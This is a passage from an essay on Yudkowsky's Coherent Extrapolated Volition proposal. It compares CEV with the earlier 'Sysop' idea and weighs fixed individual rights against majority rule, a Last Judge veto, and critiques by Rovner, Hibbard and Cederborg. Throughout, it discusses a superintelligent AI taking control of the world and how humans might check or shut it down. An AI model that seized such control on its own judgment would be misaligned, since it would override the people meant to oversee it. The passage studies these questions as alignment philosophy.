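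Robin Hanson objected in a reply to the 2008 post that wanting an AI to follow such a process is still the programmer's own desire, and that many people would see an attempt to build it as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who volunteers to divide a pie fairly is not on the same moral level as someone who takes all of it. This is a good answer to a charge of selfishness, but people could still complain, as they could have about the Sysop, that nobody had asked them before putting an AI in control.

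### Who decides, and what counts as a person's will

In 2001, the programmers were to serve as the AI's sample humans, but in 2004 Yudkowsky wanted the AI to consult a model of everyone alive. He also changed the relationship between the AI and humanity. On SL4, Michael Roy Ames had described collective volition as data that an AI would use to learn what people want. Yudkowsky replied on 12 June 2004 that the AI should instead regard its own decision-making as an approximation of what extrapolated humanity would decide.

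His practical reason was that an AI with the fixed goal of satisfying human desires might alter people to make their desires easier to satisfy. An AI that tried to decide as humanity would decide would alter people only if humanity would choose to be altered. The same worry applies to an AI whose only goal is to prevent violations of volition, since it could breed people who never object to anything.

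Under a Sysop, people make requests and the AI, as a separate party, agrees or refuses. Under CEV, you are supposed to be one of the people deciding, but you might not feel like one, because the people who decide are idealised versions of humanity that exist only in the AI's predictions. Yudkowsky also thought it would hurt us if the AI argued with us or even showed us its reasoning. Someone who disliked a Sysop could at least try to persuade it, but if she disliked the result of CEV, the AI would already have taken into account its prediction of her objection.

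In principle, people could revise the arrangement more easily under CEV. Yudkowsky wrote that "if we scream, the rules change", and that if the AI could predict the scream, the rules would change beforehand. The Sysop was open to correction too, since the AI could give up the role. But CEV builds revision into the initial design and bases corrections on humanity's volition, even if the AI's makers would have disagreed.

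CEV therefore does not guarantee the protections that made the Sysop attractive. Yudkowsky was certain that something about the future would horrify us, however good it became, just as the United States of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. For example, he wrote that humanity might abandon private property, or that everyone might be uploaded "whether they like it or not". The Sysop would have protected both property and the right to refuse uploading, but under the 2004 CEV proposal, both depended on what people would want after they had learned more and changed.

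### A man with a spare computer

If a man tried to use his spare computing power to create minds and torture them, the Sysop would answer his command with an error message, no matter how many of his neighbours approved. This is a small-scale version of the hell polis.

CEV has no such rule at the start. The AI would first extrapolate humanity's volition, including that of the man, who might turn out like Fred and be horrified by what he had wanted. If humanity's volition opposed torture, the AI would set up some arrangement to prevent it. That arrangement might even be a Sysop, in which case the man would get the same error message.

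But Yudkowsky considered it "a real possibility" that only 20 per cent of people would care about fairness even after extrapolation, and that the other 80 per cent might approve a rule letting anybody do anything with their own computing power, including creating and torturing innocent minds. The 80 per cent would lose nothing under this rule, and the victims would have no vote because they would not exist yet.

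The caring minority might still win if intensity counts. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but if the AI multiplied the number of people on each side by how strongly they felt, the 20 per cent would win by caring more than four times as much as the others. That is plausible if most of the majority did not want to torture anybody. The lower standard for preventing things would also favour a ban. But Yudkowsky had moved both considerations out of the initial dynamic, and he feared that the majority might vote to exclude the minority.

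The extrapolation itself could also create and delete minds on a vast scale, if the AI could predict people only by simulating them in such detail that the simulations became people. The Sysop would have stopped Justin Corwin from doing this for his game theory. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to use cruder models that are not conscious. He worried that this restriction might bias the result, especially about which simulations are conscious, and told readers to ask him again in a year.

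Yudkowsky expected humanity to forbid the man's experiment. He guessed that people would choose an arrangement that included a bill of rights against such things, perhaps a permanent one. He would not put that bill into the initial dynamic, but he kept open the option of shutting the AI down before it took control, possibly on the word of a Last Judge who had seen the predicted outcome.

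## Whether individual rights should be fixed in advance

Under CEV a majority could allow the torture of a mind, which a Sysop would prevent however many people wanted to allow it. Yudkowsky knew this when he proposed switching to CEV. Christian Rovner, who read a draft, said that this made him uncomfortable, and Yudkowsky included their exchange in the 2004 essay. They disagreed about whether programmers should start by giving people some rights that no later vote can remove.

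### The one-way hatch

Yudkowsky compared two ways to begin. In an individual dynamic, the AI extrapolates each person's volition separately and gives her what she would want, under rules that settle how people's wishes interact. In a collective dynamic, it extrapolates everybody and looks for a single decision. Yudkowsky thought an individual dynamic might be a good place to end up but a bad place to start. If people turn out to want private worlds, a collective dynamic can create them and stop. People who start out in private worlds have no process for changing the rules between them, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would last forever. He called this a "one-way hatch", and told Rovner that he would have recommended the individual dynamic if the hatch had opened only in the other direction.

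One of those rules must define who counts as an individual. Yudkowsky would have started with the humans then alive and let them decide whether to make chimpanzees citizens. In a world of private domains, a man who kept chimpanzees in cages could continue even after everyone else came to regard them as persons, because nobody could change the definition for him.

People in private worlds could still agree to live under majority rule, but they couldn't bind anyone who refused, such as the man with the chimpanzees. The move to private worlds could therefore be reversed only if everyone agreed, and among six billion people somebody will nearly always refuse.

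The argument doesn't require libertarianism to be false. Yudkowsky told Rovner that if libertarianism was correct, he was wrong to design a process that allowed coercion, even with the hatch, but he wasn't sure it was correct. He also recognised that he might later find himself among the 5 per cent of people whose philosophies work out to pure libertarianism, having thrown away his one chance to free humanity. He said "the hell with it", because that would still be better than being dead.

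He also distrusted fixed principles for a second reason, which he gave in arguing against something like Ten Commandments for an AI. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and an AI that cared about only ten of them would sacrifice the rest. He cited Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from harm so thoroughly that people have no liberty left. But this objection applies to an AI whose whole purpose is to follow the list. If programmers added a ban on torture to an AI that otherwise did what humanity wanted, the AI would still care about everything else.

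### Infants

A six-month-old baby's genes and parents push her toward adulthood, but Yudkowsky thought that nothing in her own mind did. An AI that extrapolated her volition from her mind alone might therefore make her an enormously capable infant instead of letting her grow up. The AI would disregard her parents' horror unless her extrapolated volition gave it weight. He had similar worries about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might lack the complexity to want what the rest of us would call rescue. He asked his readers whether they were sure they didn't want "a tyranny of the 95% majority".

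He did not think the answer was obvious. People in the thirty-second century might be used to far stranger minds and see no reason to interfere. Or they might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require any mind outside it to grow into one, much as we expect a six-year-old to reach eighteen before making certain choices. He objected that an individual dynamic settles the matter before anyone has thought about it. If he was wrong to let the majority overrule infants, the majority could correct him later.

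Growing up is a good example, and it is a problem for the Sysop too, because it is about the largest change a mind can undergo and nobody consents to it in advance. But it only counts against deriving every right from the volition of the person who holds it, not against rights in general. Existing law protects children through guardians and gives them claims they may reject, such as a claim to schooling. Programmers could in principle write down a right to grow up, but they would then have to define growing up for a mind that may live for a million years, and Yudkowsky had good reason not to want to do that.

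### Protected memory

In his June 2002 reply to Leitl, Yudkowsky argued that people might have more choices under a Friendly singleton than among several parties with root access. He attributed the difference to "protected memory," which was part of what people would get in return for accepting a single authority.

Two years later, after learning more and thinking longer, he told Rovner that he was no longer sure about ruling out every nonconsensual touch. In 2002 he had called his remark to Leitl "merely my personal evaluation", so it doesn't prove that he wanted the protection to be absolute at the time. But it does indicate how much he gave up, because a singleton running CEV might have as much control over the physical world as a Sysop, and Leitl would no longer be guaranteed the benefit that was supposed to make up for that control.

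Yudkowsky's reason was that people's effects on one another are a deep part of human life, and that much of human nature would go "kerplooey" without them. He judged that not everything lost would be inhumane. If other people can affect you, you have to care how they turn out, but with perfect protection you could hide in a cave forever without fear. He thought it might not be a bad thing to have to pay attention to the course of humankind.

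Apart from the infants, Yudkowsky gave few examples, and it is hard to tell how much the Sysop would have abolished. A rival who wins the prize you wanted affects you without your consent, and so does a friend who dies, but the Sysop would presumably have allowed both because neither touches your property. An absolute ban on nonconsensual touch would stop a stranger from dragging you out of the path of a falling tree, but few people would miss such rescues in a world where trees can't kill anybody. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger against a world in which nobody can affect anybody else at all than against the arrangement he had described in 2001.

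### Rovner's discomfort

Rovner worried about what would happen if 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity turned out to be selfish. Such a majority might let people torture minds on their own computers, take away the other 20 per cent's vote, or make sure that the 20 per cent grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky expected ordinary selfishness to stop the majority from voting itself into hell, but that would not protect anyone outside the majority.

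Yudkowsky suggested that Rovner was uncomfortable because he believed some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. But an AI, Yudkowsky argued, can find inalienable rights only in the minds of people who believe in them, so if most people's extrapolated volitions don't contain a particular right, the majority may win. Rovner said he could not see how this followed, and Yudkowsky asked whether he would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. "Not over me, but over themselves," Rovner replied. Yudkowsky answered that this was an individual dynamic, with no way to undo it later. When Rovner said that libertarianism was about not imposing your will on others, Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. Rovner thought he understood, but said it "still feels uncomfortable".

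He had reason to be, because "impose" covers two different things here. A majority that takes away a minority's vote does something to the minority. A programmer who makes this impossible stops the majority from doing it, and leaves its members with the same protection as everyone else. The rule about torture takes away only the majority's ability to torture people. Yudkowsky's reply works much better when people disagree about what a right contains. If a programmer decides that an infant's own volition must prevail, the programmer has imposed a philosophy on the infant's parents.

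Yudkowsky also thought some things were unacceptable even if a majority wanted them. He told another reader that he would decline to help people get certain things, even if they wanted them coherently, and that he thought a CEV should decline too. This is close to Rovner's view, but Yudkowsky called it one person's opinion and kept it out of the design. He thought al-Qaeda programmers would object sharply if he began writing a Bill of Rights into an AI, just as he would object to theirs.

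### How many rights would be wrong?

Yudkowsky thought that if humanity chose a permanent Bill of Rights, it would be because people would rather destroy themselves than let certain things happen. He predicted that the majority would say afterwards that nobody should have put these rights to a vote. He still refused to write them in, because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

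This argument is stronger against fixing ten rights than against fixing one. If each right had an independent 30 per cent chance of being wrong, there would be only about a 3 per cent chance that all ten were correct, but a 70 per cent chance that a single one was. The chances of error are surely not equal, either. Most people would be more confident in a ban on torturing innocent minds than in any rule about who owns Jupiter. Even this ban would need definitions of "torture" and "mind", and the Extropians had quickly found hard cases for "mind".

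Yudkowsky's view that preventing something needs less agreement than requiring it also supports a short list of prohibitions. By that standard, a programmer who forbids one narrow class of acts assumes much less responsibility than one who designs a society. Yudkowsky, who worried most about permanence, might have answered that a prohibition nobody can remove is different from one that humanity can lift.

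### Could a majority close the hatch too?

A collective process can also take irreversible steps. If the 80 per cent exclude the others from the first vote, the 20 per cent cannot undo the exclusion, because only the majority can reverse it. The eternal Bill of Rights would be irreversible too, though in a good cause. Yudkowsky wrote that an initial dynamic should not have "already taken one-way steps", but he was restricting the programmers, and humanity could still take such a step on the first day.

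The choice depends on whether the programmers' permanent mistakes or extrapolated humanity's would do more expected harm. Let *a* be the chance that the programmers' fixed right contains a serious error, and *A* the harm this would do. Let *b* be the chance that extrapolated humanity permanently discards a right it should have kept, and *B* the harm from that. Fixing the right in advance is better if *aA* is less than *bB*. If *a* is 30 per cent and *b* is 1 per cent, *B* must be more than thirty times *A* for this to hold. That is easy to believe for the ban on torture, since a badly drawn ban might deprive people of some harmless simulations, while having no ban might lead to trillions of victims. For a fixed division of the planets, *B* might not even be larger than *A*.

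A fixed right could also come with a procedure for changing it. Suppose the programmers include both the ban on torture and a rule that each person's own volition governs her, and let 90 per cent of extrapolated humanity amend either. Yudkowsky's 95 per cent majority could then rescue the infants, but his 80 per cent majority could not legalise torture. This starting point would protect individuals without being irreversible. Yudkowsky could rightly call it a collective dynamic with a high threshold, but then his argument works only against rights that nobody can ever amend.

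High thresholds for change protect whatever the founders happened to write, which worried Yudkowsky about his own rules on agreement. Three quarters of the states must ratify an amendment to the United States Constitution. In 1860, fifteen of the thirty-three states allowed slavery, and any nine of them could have blocked an amendment against it. The country did not abolish slavery by amendment until 1865, after a civil war.

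A constitution can make some rules harder to change than others. The German Basic Law of 1949 lets two-thirds majorities in parliament change most of its articles, but forbids any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity. A designer who copied this would make one or two prohibitions permanent and everything else amendable. Yudkowsky's worry about permanent mistakes would then apply only to those prohibitions.

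### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky allowed one safeguard from outside the process. The programmers might appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop it, but could not ask for changes. He regarded changing a running CEV as taking over the world, whereas stopping it was refusing to take part, which anyone may do. He wasn't certain that a judge would be necessary, and expected the theory of Friendly AI to settle how much checking was enough.

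A judge who can only say yes or no can't secure any particular right. She might see a future in which nearly everybody flourishes and a few people suffer badly. Yudkowsky wrote that saying no would leave humanity no worse off. But he believed that other AI projects were likely to kill everyone if his own failed, so she might reasonably approve a good deal of injustice. He imagined her looking at the weeping parents of the super-infants, reading the learned philosophy that justified what had happened to their children, and having to decide whether to shut the AI down because of it.

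She might also be wrong. Yudkowsky worked on a later account of the idea, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a 2016 page on the technical explanation website Arbital. It imagines ancient Greeks who build a CEV-guided AI, peek at the result and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in combat. If they trust their horror, they stop a future better than their own, but if they refuse to look, they may miss a bug that turns them all into paperclips.

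Repeated refusals would turn the veto into a way of choosing the future. Yudkowsky would have let the programmers try about three designs but thought sixteen would be far too many. If each design had a one-in-four chance of producing a future that the judge liked, she would get one within three tries about 58 per cent of the time, and within sixteen about 99 per cent of the time. One suggestion on the Arbital page for keeping information from leaking out after a refusal is to put the judge in a room with explosives that go off if she answers 0. This would discourage frivolous vetoes but might also discourage serious ones.

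### Hibbard's objections

In his 2005 critique, Hibbard complained that the theory envisioned a "final" state of the human future, when all of history suggests a process without an end. This is unfair to the essay, because Yudkowsky said that he did not expect humankind to use CEV forever and wanted the first process to be replaceable. But the complaint applies to the Bill of Rights that might bind all successors, and to the moment when the programmers set the AI "irrevocably in motion".

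Hibbard preferred a continuing interaction between the superintelligence and humanity. His AI would recognise human happiness and unhappiness, combine everyone's into one value and learn what makes people happy in the long run, giving extra weight to unhappiness. This would help the 20 per cent in Rovner's case, because the AI would still count their unhappiness if a majority took away their vote. The AI would do less for minds on somebody's spare computer, because Hibbard's formula adds up human happiness, so somebody would again have to decide in advance who counts.

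Hibbard also thought Yudkowsky neglected politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he had accused the Singularity Institute of contempt for the democratic process. He expected the most powerful AIs to belong to corporations and governments, which would give them values such as profit and military power unless a strong public movement forced them not to. He wanted elected governments to require AI designers to protect everyone's interests, and an agency to monitor the designers. The restrictions would come from voters, who could debate them and change them in later elections.

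That is a real alternative to leaving the matter to programmers or to an extrapolated humanity that exists only inside a computer. But it would have American voters set the rules for a machine that governs everyone. Hibbard did not fully trust governments either. In 2005 he predicted that if the Institute came close to succeeding, the US government would take over its project and threaten its staff with prison. He cited George Davida, a Wisconsin professor whose encryption work the government suppressed after he filed for a patent in 1977. If that prediction was correct, Yudkowsky's choice of which rights to include would hardly matter.

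### Fanatics and a parliament

The 2016 page also describes a way to protect minorities without fixed rights. It uses Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates bargain and can use most of their limited influence on the questions they care about most. A small group that feels strongly about animals could protect them against a majority that hardly cares.

Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, found that the same model could let people who want to hurt everyone else control the future. The delegates must bargain as though a randomly drawn vote would decide the outcome. A few fanatics who believe that heretics deserve eternal torture would therefore have a small chance of getting their way, and everyone else would have to make concessions to prevent this. The fanatics could demand a lesser punishment for heretics that might still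 be unimaginably bad.

Yudkowsky accepted the point and added a note to Arbital with illustrative figures. If a good future is worth 1 to an ordinary person, hell is worth −100, and 1 per cent of people want hell for others, then the random draw is worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01. An ordinary person would be slightly better off letting the 1 per cent have everything, as long as they left her with a future worth 0. Dropping the random draw removes this threat, but Cederborg thought that any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else, which Rovner had worried about nineteen years earlier.

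Cederborg's remedy is to give each person some control over whether other people's wishes about them count. The AI would count a wish about someone only if it expressed concern for that person's well-being or if that person approved of counting it. It would ignore the fanatics' wishes but still count the parents' wish for their baby to grow up. Because this safeguard is part of a collective process, programmers can protect individuals without confining them to private worlds.

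The rule protects less than the Sysop did. If someone wants Steve uploaded for his own good, the AI would count that wish even if Steve objected, because it comes from concern for his well-being. The rule also covers only the people whose volitions the AI extrapolates. The victims on the spare computer don't exist yet, so wishes about them don't need their approval. To cover them, a programmer would have to add something very like the Sysop's ban on mistreating any mind, present or future.

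Arbital has a separate plan for a selfish majority, now supposed to be 90 per cent of people rather than 80. The AI first extrapolates everyone. It then extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed, and they can accept or reject the first result but not alter it. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's thinking that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power. The contributors vote again, and the AI shuts down if they reject this result too. People who think it is all right to act without regard for others have no grounds to complain when others leave out that part of their thinking.

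In 2004 Yudkowsky disliked weighting people by wisdom and kindness, which he said "smacks of disenfranchisement". He also warned that anyone who adjusts CEV to make it come out right might as well abandon it. He did allow a few fallbacks, including an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people, so the later plan is not a complete reversal. But the later plan gives the project's contributors a veto that billions of other people lack, and it filters out a kind of selfishness before the second count. Rovner was correct that a majority needs some limit, but the plan doesn't give individuals the right he wanted, since a victim would still depend on the contributors to object for her.

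### How much should a superintelligence do for people?

Yudkowsky kept the individualism behind protected memory. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he called himself "strongly individualistic" and said his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. But in the same list of positions, he wrote that the "good guys" do not build an AI that values libertarianism, socialism or anything else the programmers favour.

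In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky (2008) raises a problem that a rule about consent can't solve. He discusses the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's novels where people live pleasantly for about four hundred years while superintelligent Minds run everything important. An imaginary reader suggests a law against big Minds meddling with small ones without their consent. Yudkowsky replies that the Minds' mere presence is a problem because they take over the role of main character, even if they never meddle. If a Mind proves your theorem a second before you do, it hasn't touched anything you own, so a Sysop would have no reason to stop it.

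Yudkowsky wanted existing people to grow into Minds gradually, without superintelligences competing on "their playing field" in the meantime. A commenter pointed out that among six billion people, at least one would want to become a Mind immediately. A Sysop would have granted her request. To slow her down for everyone else's sake, the AI would have to overrule her decision about her own mind, which is the sort of interference Yudkowsky hated when it happened to him. He did not try to settle this in advance, and wrote that CEV "carefully avoids filling in any moral parameters not yet determined".

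The following month, in *Free to Optimize*, he gave a reason to keep rules stable even when they are imperfect. He had once thought it foolish for judges to follow old precedents when they could use newer knowledge. Then he learned the usual justification, that people need to know what the law will be in order to plan. Law doesn't have to make the world perfect if it gives people a predictable setting in which to improve their own lives. A comment under the essay, apparently his, proposes a constitutional rule that one person must be able to read the entire law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night.

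The value of predictability somewhat supports Rovner's side. A woman who knows that nobody can ever take her body or her home can make plans for a thousand years, which she could not do if extrapolated humanity might reconsider those rights next week. But she needs the guarantee only once she is living under it, so the first process could adopt it on her behalf. Predictability is therefore a good argument for eventually having firm rights, but a weaker one for having the programmers choose them.

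Yudkowsky later postponed the question further. According to Arbital, CEV is far too difficult a goal for anyone's first advanced AI, which should do some limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger. People could agree beforehand to attempt CEV with the second AI. In his 2023 note on Cederborg, Yudkowsky added that anyone who could not reliably spot the flaw in the random draw, "potentially including Eliezer", was not smart enough to implement CEV, and that unenhanced humans probably shouldn't try.

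By January 2026, according to Mindplex, he considered Friendly AI a failed project because developers build systems whose inner workings they cannot inspect. That makes Rovner's proposal as impractical as his own, since programmers who cannot tell what goals a system has cannot check whether it will respect a Bill of Rights or ask humanity for one.
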